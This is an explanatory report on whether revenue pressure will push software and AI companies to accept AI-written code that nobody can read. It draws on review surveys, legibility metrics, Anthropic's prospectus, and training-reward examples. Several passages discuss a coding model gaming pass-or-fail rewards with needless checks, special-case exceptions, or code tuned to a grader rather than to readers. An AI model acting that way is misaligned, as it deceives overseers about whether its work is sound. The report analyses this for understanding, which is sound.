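# Will commercial pressure lead developers to give up readable AI-written code?

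## The claim and what is needed to follow it

A programmer writes software as text, called source code, which a computer then carries out. Another programmer can read the same text years later and work out what the program does and why. Code is legible to the extent that a competent person can do this in the time available. Since 2025, language models have written a large and growing share of source code, both at ordinary software companies and at the laboratories that build the models. The claim is that the drive for revenue will make these organisations accept code that people cannot read, or that nobody takes the time to read. The slogan "the number must go up" sums up the reasoning that organisations will choose a better quarterly figure over readable code when they cannot have both.

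### From a request to a running product

Suppose an online shop refunds the wrong amount of sales tax when customers return part of an order. An engineer describes the fault in a sentence or two of plain English and gives the description to a coding agent, a language model that reads a codebase (all of a product's source files), edits files, runs programs and repeats these steps until the task is done. The agent looks for the files that deal with refunds, changes some lines and runs the tests, which are small programs that run the code on a known case and compare the result with the right answer. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and runs the tests again. No person needs to be involved during this process.

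The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that shows every line added or removed, usually with a short explanation. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and either approves it or sends it back with comments. After approval, the team merges the change into the main codebase, from which it builds the version that customers use. Other people and agents will later build on that code.

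Code review is the step at which a person is supposed to understand the code. Passing tests show that refunds are correct in the cases somebody thought to test. They would pass whether the agent corrected the tax formula or wrote an exception that covers only the tested orders, but someone reading the code would probably notice the difference quickly.

Programs can also review code. In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leads by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote, as Inc. Russia reported. But 82% said people still check most or all AI-written code by hand. So the claim is mostly a forecast that companies will drop human review or let it become a formality.

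### How much code AI writes

The companies that build the models report the highest shares. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. He described this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but did not explain what approval involves.

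All of these figures are self-reported, and the companies count differently. Anthropic's 80% covers lines that reached production and that its records can trace to Claude. Its leaders had already been quoting 90% or more on a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic does not define "contribution" in its listing papers, and the word could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change in what was counted. The company also acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the 90% figure when it first circulated in 2025. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and a high share helps advertise it.

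Outside the AI laboratories the numbers are lower and harder to compare. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, studied the programming records of 718 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the best source so far on what happens after a company adopts coding agents. By March 2026, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, yet agents accounted for only 10.8% of pull requests, according to UA.News' summary, *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania*. That may understate the AI share, since an engineer can have a model write the code and then open the pull request under their own name. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reported the survey,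 added that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. An older and stricter count, which Fortune (2026) cited in January from the journal *Science*, found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers published on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The volume of code affects who reads it more than the share that AI writes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the three months to the end of September, the company put the average volume per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. When Anthropic published the lower figure, it warned that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. But even at that figure, anyone who wants to inspect all the code has eight times as many lines to read.

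### Why it matters whether anyone reads

Training a language model produces an enormous table of numbers, which nobody can read line by line like source code to see what the model will do. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, compare this to the human genome, which laboratories can sequence in full but still mostly cannot interpret. But the programs that prepare the model's training data, run the training, score the results and monitor for misbehaviour are ordinary text. When an AI system writes these programs, reading them is one of the few direct ways to check what it has built.

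Claude now also helps write that text. Anthropic told investors that Claude runs experiments, processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic also warned that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate". An unread mistake in a shop's refund code costs the shop some money, but a mistake in the code that grades a new model for safety could go unnoticed because the grades look fine.

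### Two groups called developers

The word "developers" covers two groups whose interests differ. An AI developer trains and sells the models that write code, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. A software organisation is any company or project that uses such models to build its software, such as a bank or a few volunteers who maintain a free program.

An AI developer earns money when customers use its models, and through training it influences what kind of code those models tend to write. If the code is hard to follow, most of the problems occur in the customers' codebases. Software organisations that use these models have to fix the code and are responsible when it fails. They have more reason than the developer to care about readability but less control over it, because they can only choose among the models on sale, instruct them, and decide how much of the code someone must read before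 it is merged.

The distinction is not clean, because AI developers also build their own software. Business Standard reported that since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock awards. Anthropic therefore has to deal with any messy code its models write for it. It is also growing very fast, with revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. How a bank reviews code is weak evidence of what such a company will reward in training, and vice versa.

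### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Organisations steer by a target number, a measured quantity such as revenue, pull requests merged or a benchmark score.
2. Legibility lowers that number in the short run.
3. The costs of illegible code come late or fall on other people, so the number does not register them.
4. Those who see this cannot hold out against it.

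Therefore organisations will give legibility up.

The argument works even if everyone involved is careful and well informed, but all four premises have to hold, at least roughly. Each premise can be true to a degree, so a company might lose only some legibility.

Organisations that steer by numbers are easy to find, and the AI share of code has become one of those numbers. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% and then 75%, and that Meta set itself a similar target for the middle of 2026. Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* reports that the Russian technology company Yandex wanted at least 75% of its programmers to use AI regularly by the end of 2026 and reached that level in September. An organisation that also measures readability or defects, and puts those measures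 ahead of revenue when they conflict, would count against the premise. Anthropic's statement that it does not reward staff for lines of code is weak evidence of this, because it rules out one bad target but leaves open what the company does reward.

Keeping code readable can have drawbacks at two points, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. The first is when the code is written, because a model might work faster or produce better-performing programs if nobody required the result to be readable. This part of the premise would fail if agents wrote clear code without taking longer or losing performance, or if clear code helped the agents themselves. Anthropic provides some evidence that this could happen. It counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it, and it reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than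 human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. These are the opinions of people who work for the company that sells Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that not all of its staff share them.

People also spend time reading the code, and the figures for this are more reliable. Because firms adopted coding agents at different dates, Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. After adoption, the number of pull requests rose by 23%, and the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. Any manager who wants more merged code this quarter can see that review is taking up time. The premise would fail here only if reading saved at least as much time as it took within the quarter, for instance by preventing repairs that would take longer than the review.

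It is less clear whether the costs of bad code stay hidden. Leahy and Alfour think that across AI as a whole, the costs fall on outsiders, and they compare AI companies to chemical firms that pollute a river that other people drink from. A cost that reached the company responsible within months, in a form its managers track, would count against the premise. Chen and Stratton found that firms in their sample produced 30% more lines of code after adopting agents, but there was no statistically significant change in how fast they finished planned tasks. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, which suggests that weak code did show up early and inside the firm.

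However, it showed up largely because people were reading the code. A firm that stopped reviewing would remove the delay but also lose the warning, and would then depend on noticing failures after release. Many firms are poorly placed to do that. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their companies count the defects that surface after release, while 30% said their companies track how much AI they use.

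Leahy and Alfour describe how ordinary software, once it outgrows its makers' understanding, becomes so tangled that adding a feature or fixing a fault is close to impossible. They call this software senescence. If they are right, a company that neglects legibility will eventually harm its own product, but it is unclear whether the harm will come soon enough to influence a decision made this quarter.

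The last premise, that people who see all this cannot hold out, would be doubtful if companies had kept a strict reading requirement and held on to their market even though the requirement visibly set them back. A rule that bound all competitors equally would also weaken the premise, because no company would then gain by giving way. Anthropic reasons similarly about the speed of AI development in general. It thinks a slowdown would likely be good if it could be made to work, but it fears that a company slowing down alone would only let less cautious ones catch up.

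### The exchange over Conjecture's roadmap

Connor Leahy, who co-wrote the 2024 roadmap and heads the AI company Conjecture, argued this last point with a reader in the roadmap's online comments in December of that year. The roadmap proposes building AI as far as possible out of plain code and small, well-understood parts. Their disagreement was therefore about the legibility of AI systems themselves rather than the programs they write, but it applies to those programs too.

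The commenter objected that engineers often trade legibility for capability, and that anyone following Conjecture's plan could do the same. Leahy replied that whoever made that trade would no longer be following the plan. He granted that this was not an interesting answer and called the matter a problem of governance: "The choice to choose illegible capabilities is a political one." The commenter thought it unwise to rely on governance here, because the boundary between legible and illegible is fuzzy and the incentive toward capability is huge. In the commenter's view, Leahy was betting both that the technology would make the boundary easy to see and let legible systems roughly compete, and that governments would care enough about assigning blame for failures to accept a delay in capabilities.

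Leahy told another commenter that he thought such political questions were hard, but possible and necessary to solve. In the roadmap, he and Alfour also refuse to blame "The Incentives" alone, because the companies concerned have hired lobbyists to keep regulation away. That is a fair point against fatalism, since companies that spend money to shape the rules are not simply subject to them.

The two positions are closer than they sound. An industry or a legislature can make a choice that a single firm can't make if it expects its rivals to go the other way. Leahy's answer is about the collective choice, and the commenter doubts that anyone will make it in time. For AI-written code, that doubt depends on whether an inspector could tell legible code from illegible code reliably enough to enforce a rule, and on how much a company would lose by following it.

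## What it means for code to be legible

The legibility of code depends on the text, who is reading it and how much time they have, so an inspector enforcing a rule about legible code would have to consider all three. Someone who has maintained a shop's refund system for five years might check a change to it in ten minutes, while an equally good engineer from another team might need a day. If the company allows fifteen minutes per change, the code is legible only to the first engineer.

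In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much the legibility of code depends on its reader. Each of their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional programmers, wrote one short piece of Java unaided, produced another with a language model's help, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each piece and timed how long participants took to find them. Participants took an estimated 32.5 seconds per error in code they had written, 41.6 seconds in code they had prompted a model to write, and 87.2 seconds in code they had never seen. The difference between self-written and prompted code was only just statistically significant. Memory explains part of these differences. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in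 their own code, and for 34% of those they found in the prompted code.

Reviewers usually haven't seen the code in a change before, but if a person wrote it, at least one colleague knows it well. If an agent wrote it and nobody followed along, the code is new to everyone on the team, so all of them will be slow to understand it at first.

### One function written three ways

Take the shop that refunds sales tax on returned goods, and suppose that some goods, such as books, carry no tax. Prices are in cents. A clear version of the calculation in the programming language Python might look like this:

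```python
def tax_to_refund(returned_items, tax_rate):
    # Only goods that were taxed when sold count towards the refund.
    taxed_value = 0
    for item in returned_items:
        if item.was_taxed:
            taxed_value += item.price_paid
    return round(taxed_value * tax_rate)
```

Even someone who has never programmed can nearly follow this function. It goes through the returned items, adds up the prices of the taxed ones, multiplies the sum by the tax rate and rounds to the nearest cent. Suppose the team has three tests, all at a 10% tax rate: a $20 shirt should give a refund of $2, the same shirt with an untaxed book should also give $2, and an empty return should give nothing. The function passes all three.

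A reviewer who sees the rule this plainly can also see that the function wrongly applies one tax rate to everything. If the shop charges 10% on clothes and 5% on food, any return that includes both will produce the wrong refund, and no test covers that case.

The next version passes the same tests but is full of checks (`None` is Python's marker for a missing value):

```python
def tax_to_refund(returned_items, tax_rate):
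    if returned_items is None:
        return 0
    if len(returned_items) == 0:
        return 0
    if tax_rate is None:
        return 0
    taxed_value = 0
    for item in returned_items:
        if item is not None:
            if item.was_taxed:
                if item.price_paid > 0:
                    taxed_value += item.price_paid
    return round(taxed_value * tax_rate)
```

For each check, the reviewer has to look elsewhere in the codebase to find out whether the case can arise. If the rest of the program never sends missing values, most of these lines do nothing. If it does, one of them is harmful, because when the tax rate is missing, this version refunds no tax and gives no warning, while the clear version stops with an error that somebody will notice. The check for positive prices could also make the function refund too much, because it would skip a discount recorded as an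 item with a negative price. The mistake about the single rate is still there, but a reviewer who has spent ten minutes on missing values may never get to it.

The compressed version fits on one line:

```python
tax_to_refund = lambda r, x: round(sum(i.price_paid * i.was_taxed for i in r) * x)
```

To follow this line, a reader has to know that Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so multiplying by `was_taxed` removes the untaxed goods. An experienced Python programmer would probably work that out within a minute, so the line is fairly legible on its own, but a product made of fifty thousand such lines would not be.

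All three versions contain the same mistake, so legibility is different from correctness. Legible code can be wrong, but a reader has a good chance of finding the mistake.

Legible code is also different from tidy code. The version full of checks has neat indentation and sensible names, but it is the hardest of the three to judge. A formatting program can fix spacing in seconds without making the logic easier to follow. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021), a review of 54 studies with human readers, uses "legibility" only for visual features such as spacing and line breaks, and "readability" for whatever helps people understand the code. This report uses "legibility" for both.

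Documentation helps as long as it is accurate. If someone changes the clear version to also refund tax on untaxed goods but doesn't update the comment, the comment will mislead the next reader. Access to the source helps even less by itself, since publishing the one-line version would let anyone see it without making it easier to understand.

Whether anyone has read the code also matters, but it is separate from whether the code is legible. Clear code stays legible even if nobody opens the file, and someone can read code carefully and still misunderstand it. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) uses older data in which 63 students and developers read short Java functions and answered three questions about each. In 304 of 440 cases, the reader claimed to have understood the function, but in 89 of those 304 they got at most one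 question right. A reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

### Four ways to lose it

Padding or compression can make code harder to follow line by line, as in the refund example. Code can also stay clear line by line but become too much for the available people to read. For example, Anthropic's staff may be right that Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but that doesn't reduce the amount to read, and each engineer now merges eight times as much code as before.

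People can also stop reading code that they could easily follow. In interviews after Oertel and colleagues' experiment, ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. Each task was a single function, so difficulty and length can't have been much of an obstacle. One participant said that the tests had passed and the rest was "a problem for my future self".

Legibility would be lost most completely if a model produced the running program directly, or did the program's job itself, leaving no source text to read. More reviewers or time would not help in that case.

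Evidence of one of these losses is easy to mistake for evidence of another. If complexity scores rise across a codebase, its lines may be getting harder to follow, but the scores don't measure whether anyone reads the code. If a company merges half its pull requests without review, people there have stopped reading that code, though it may still be easy to read. Longer review times could come from harder lines or from more of them, and they also show that someone is still reviewing the code.

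The remedies differ too. An AI developer could train its models to write clearer code, but that would not help a team that has given up on reviewing it. This affects the argument about commercial pressure, because a company might pay nothing extra for clear code and still produce more of it than people can read.

### What the measures can and cannot show

A rule on legibility would be easy to enforce if a program could score legibility. One widely used score, cyclomatic complexity, counts the places where the code can take one path or another and adds one. The clear refund function has a loop and one `if`, so it scores 3. The version padded with checks has a loop and six `if`s, so it scores 8, which correctly marks it as worse. The compressed one-line version has a loop and no `if`, so it scores 2, the best result of the three, even though it is harder to read than the clear version.

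In 2017 Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, introduced a rival score called cognitive complexity, which adds extra points when one branch sits inside another. By this measure the clear version scores 3 and the version full of checks scores 13, which seems closer to a reader's experience. But the one-liner still gets a better score than the clear version.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, checked the newer score against about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People tended to take longer over code with higher scores and to rate it as harder. The results were mixed for how correctly people understood the code, which matters most to an inspector. Earlier researchers had tested 121 other measures, including the cyclomatic score, and found that none tracked understanding. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting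 Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, still describe the link between such scores and human behaviour as weak "at best".

These scores fall short partly because they describe a whole function, while readers tend to get stuck at particular points, as *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) concludes from eye-tracking and brain-activity research. Following the one-line refund function, for example, depends on understanding one odd multiplication. The scores also leave out the reader, even though legibility is defined by the reader as well as the code.

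Duplication, the share of code that repeats code elsewhere, is a narrower measure than legibility. If an agent pastes a refund rule into five files, each copy is as clear as the original, but someone may correct one copy without knowing about the other four.

Another approach is to count the warnings from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it and flags whatever looks unsafe. These warnings can coincide with code that is harder to follow. For example, if a function needs the tenth entry of a list that may have only eight, it can either check the length first or try to read the entry and catch the resulting error. The behaviour is the same, but checking first is easier to follow, and many analysis tools flag the other method. An earlier meta-analysis found a small correlation, 0.23, between such warnings and human difficulty. But when De Silva and colleagues added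 the number of warnings to models that predict how well people understand code, the predictions did not get significantly better.

The remaining method is to run timed tests with people, as in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues. These tests come closest to the definition because they time real readers, but they are slow and costly, and the code in them is usually short. Participants in that experiment did not have to understand how forty files fit together. Some tests with people are also weaker than others because they measure only participants' opinions, as did 9 of the 54 studies that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed.

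The inspector could easily enforce a limit on a complexity score, but a coding agent could meet it by squeezing loops into single lines. The inspector could instead give a sample of changes to engineers who had not seen them and ask what each change does. This would test whether engineers can understand the code, but it would take up the time that the company hoped to save.

### Debts outside the code

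Software engineers have long used the term technical debt for the later work that a shortcut in the code creates. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that the term covers only one of three layers. She describes a team of students on her entrepreneurship course who had been building a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

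She calls the loss of a team's shared understanding cognitive debt. Its signs include changes that have unexpected effects, newcomers who cannot get started, and a system that only one person still understands. Intent debt is the lack of any record of what the system is for and why it works as it does. The three kinds of debt make each other worse. People who don't understand a system make poor changes to it, and the messier code is then harder to understand.

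Storey draws on a classroom story and other people's research, so the model is better at sorting problems than at showing how common they are. Still, it explains how a codebase can score well on every tool while the team is in trouble. Cognitive debt grows if people stop reading clear code, though they can reduce it by going back and reading. Intent debt is harder to repair because it affects the "why" in the definition of legibility. A reader can see that the refund function skips untaxed goods, but can't tell from the code whether the shop's accountants asked for that or an agent guessed it. Storey warns that such reasons can be impossible to recover later.

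Missing reasons become an immediate problem when someone has to review the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a pull request looks finished but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. A correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains it. An author who says plainly what is missing can make even an unfinished change easy to review.

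The survey covered 239 people from 31 countries, recruited through emails to developers active in open-source projects and posts on LinkedIn. Almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks had passed, once for a human author and once for an AI. The largest gap was for refactoring, or reorganising code without changing its behaviour, which 52% were likely to accept from a human and 20% from an AI. Few would accept changes to security-sensitive code from either.

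These answers describe what people say they would do. The question about AI always came second and mentioned the lack of human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. Even so, the answers fit what reviewers wrote in their own words. They could assume that someone understood a colleague's code, but they wanted evidence with AI-written code, and about 65% said a vague, generic description made them more likely to postpone or skip the review.

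### Hard cases

Websites often send browsers minified code, from which a tool has stripped the spaces and meaningful names so that pages load faster. Hardly anyone can read it, but the company's engineers don't need to, because they work on the original and can regenerate the minified file at any time. Legibility should therefore be judged on the text that people maintain. An outside inspector who receives only the minified file doesn't have the original to read, and if an agent wrote code directly in that form, no readable original would exist.

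A mathematical proof written in the language Lean is a kind of program, and a checker confirms every step. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes how a start-up called Math Inc used AI to turn Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions into about 200,000 lines of Lean. The people who maintain Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs, were unhappy because the text had no intelligible definitions or intermediate results they could build on. Somebody would still have to rework the one-off proof into general, reusable parts, a process the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization.

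Length alone does not make a proof illegible. The proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 works as specified is also about 200,000 lines long, but people spent some 20 person-years writing it, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and they had to understand what they were writing. Mathematicians can read Viazovska's own proof of her theorem, so they know why it is true, but they can't follow the 200,000 lines of Lean that confirm it. By the definition, the Lean text is correct and illegible. How much that matters depends on what people want from it. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem holds can rely on the checker, although checkers have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one in Lean that took its maintainers five days to fix completely. Bessis, who thinks the point of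 mathematics is understanding, grants that proofs nobody understands may still have significant value, but he thinks they add nothing to the shared body of mathematics that people build on.

Code can also suit agents better than people. An agent can search thousands of files for a name in seconds, so it may cope well with a rule scattered over forty files, which a person would struggle to follow. OpenAI has pursued this kind of legibility for agents. This report does not count it as legibility, because an agent's understanding of the code does not help the people responsible for the code understand it.

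The boundary is less clear if a tool can translate unreadable code into a readable form. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recalls older programming tools that store a program in a form people may not be able to read and generate readable views on request. He wonders whether future source code might be stored this way too, in a form designed to express as much as possible in few tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. If an engineer could work from the readable view in the time available, and the view always matched what the program did, the code would pass the test, though the engineer would have to trust the tool that produced the view.

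## What revenue rewards and what legibility costs

Whether a coding agent writes the clear refund function or the one full of checks depends largely on what its developer rewarded during training, and developers train for what sells. Anthropic is the easiest company to examine because it had to disclose its finances for its stock-market listing. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in late October.

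### How coding earns money

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. In Menlo Ventures' November 2025 survey of 495 US business buyers, Anthropic had 40% of spending on language models overall but 54% of spending on coding, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic.

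Claude Code alone had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, over twice the rate at the start of January, according to a company announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. Amplifying's *Claude Code* notes that the prospectus gives no newer figure for the product, but the prospectus does show that the top 5% of Claude Code's business users spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter as the average business user who did not use it. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) puts the average for non-coding users at under $75 a month. If both figures describe the same group, the heaviest coders spend up to about $1,500 a month each.

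Anthropic also can't easily afford a slowdown. It has promised to buy so much computing power that weaker demand would squeeze its margins (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that the contracts could add up to $807 billion, though Anthropic can cancel some of them. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers can cut their spending at any time.

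Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But that purpose is too broad to determine how readable Claude's code should be.

The first premise, that organisations steer by a target number, therefore fits AI developers fairly well where the number is revenue. It is less clear that revenue depends on passing tests. The best-known coding benchmarks, the SWE-bench family, give a model a real problem from an open-source project and run tests on its solution. Investors look at these scores. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) gives Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, and first cites Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for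 OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It then says the real advantage is Claude Code, which customers have built into their working routines.

Customers also seem to react to things the scores leave out. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because the practical quality of its models was poor for a time. He lists Opus 4.8, the model with the ten-point lead, among the models people disliked. He also mentions a strong rival model and a possible summer lull, and practical quality covers much more than readable code. His account is therefore weak evidence that buyers pay for legibility, and stronger evidence that a high score is not enough to keep them happy.

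### Writing the reward down

After a language model has learned from a large body of existing text and code, its developer can train it further by reinforcement learning. In coding, the model receives a task, such as the faulty tax refund, and makes many attempts at it. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward. The training process then adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the rewarded attempts becomes more likely. The simplest reward is pass or fail:

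reward = 1 if the code passes every test, and 0 if it does not.

All three versions of the refund function would earn a reward of 1. Because this reward neither penalises nor favours clear code, it will not correct the model's behaviour if the model drifts towards the version full of checks.

A developer who wanted legible code could add a second term:

reward = *T* + *w* × *L*

Here *T* is the pass-or-fail result, *L* is a legibility score between 0 and 1, and *w* is the weight the developer gives to legibility. Real training rewards are more complicated, and companies mostly keep them secret, but this formula is enough to explain the second premise.

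Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can write code in two styles. Its clear style passes the tests 80% of the time and has a legibility score of 0.9. Its defensive style passes 84% of the time and has a legibility score of 0.4. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, training favours the defensive style. If the reward also includes the legibility score, with a weight of 0.1, the clear style earns 0.89 on average and the defensive style 0.88, so training favours the clear style. The two styles earn the same average reward at a weight of 0.08.

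In this example, the legibility tax is the four points of test success that the developer gives up. A rival that leaves out the legibility term can advertise the higher score. But if the clear style also passed 84% of the time, any positive weight on legibility would favour it, and the tax would be zero. So the second premise depends on whether legible code does worse on tests and on what it costs to obtain *L*.

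### What it takes to score legibility

It is easy to set up a training task that rewards passing tests or getting a high rating, but much harder to set up one that rewards writing code people can easily build on, or guiding a person through doing the work themselves. A test returns the same result every time, within seconds. Measuring legibility directly would mean paying engineers to read many attempts, and a simple formula like cyclomatic complexity would reward code compressed into one line.

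Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, tried to measure code quality more fully in a benchmark of 150 tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria. Each task took over 40 hours, so the whole set took at least 6,000, or about three years of full-time work for one person, although much of this time went into checking correctness as well as quality.

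Each criterion is either a "blocker" or a "non-blocker". A blocker is a problem that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change, such as a wrong result or edits to unrelated files. Code with any blocker scores zero. Readability and style are usually non-blockers, which raise or lower the score of a change that has already passed. A language model grades non-blockers by comparing the code with a written description of what the maintainer wants. Unreadable code can therefore usually still pass, but it loses points.

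One task shows what ordinary tests miss. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. A user would see the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this point a blocker, so the solution failed.

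When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models tested, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A low score can mean broken code as well as ugly code, so these figures don't isolate legibility. Cognition also designed the benchmark and has a product to sell, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the updated version the rating "Not enough info". Still, Cognition has opened the evaluation to all AI developers, and if buyers start comparing these scores, developers will be under pressure to raise a score that partly measures legibility.

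Language models can also grade code during training, far more cheaply than engineers can. They already give useful comments in code review, and a developer could turn these into the score *L* without a scientific breakthrough. The work would be fiddly, and the developer would have to value clean code more than the next few points on a benchmark. The model might also learn to write code that scores well rather than code that people can follow.

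### Why passing tests might favour needless checks

By early 2025, some programmers had noticed that newer models wrote code that was more likely to work but less pleasant to read. They compared it with code from the original GPT-4, which tended to write short, clear functions that often failed. The newer code checked its inputs repeatedly and handled situations that could never arise.

Their explanation is that a model in training usually has to get the code right without a person to help it debug. Suppose an extra check in the refund function makes one attempt in 500 pass that would otherwise fail, because one of the tests leaves out the tax rate and expects a refund of zero. If the reward is pass or fail, the check raises the average reward by 0.002 without lowering the reward in the other 499 attempts, so training will tend to keep it. In the shop, the same check would hide a missing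 tax rate. With a legibility weight of 0.1, the check would reduce the total reward if it lowered the legibility score by more than 0.02.

This is a conjecture from people who compared examples of code but did not train otherwise identical models on different rewards. Other parts of training could have the same effect, for instance if the people who rate a model's answers prefer code that looks thorough. Programmers also noticed that OpenAI's o3 left out comments and sometimes deleted existing ones, which is hard to explain as excessive caution. That fits a reward that does not depend on legibility, so that small pressures elsewhere in training determine whether code becomes bloated or terse.

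If the conjecture is right, longer exercises may be a fairly cheap remedy. In a short exercise, the model never has to work with the code again. If the exercise continued through twenty further changes to the same codebase, messy early code could make the later tests harder to pass, and a pass-or-fail reward would begin to favour cleaner code. But the reward would favour code that is easy for the model to work with, which might not be easy for a person.

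### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) offers better evidence of what tests miss. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. Five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written them for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

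Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem, so the gap is partly due to errors the tests missed.

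This shows that a developer can raise its benchmark score without producing code that maintainers want. But one comparison between models suggests that better code need not lower the score. Of the 95 tasks, the maintainers received 60 test-passing changes from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR describes the improvement as mostly in code quality. METR also found OpenAI's GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, though 61 of its changes had passed the tests. Since models with nearly equal test results differed this much, developers' training choices probably affect code quality.

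The agents in the study had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. If so, this kind of legibility would take little extra work. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so the study provides little evidence on whether people can follow a large change spread over many files.

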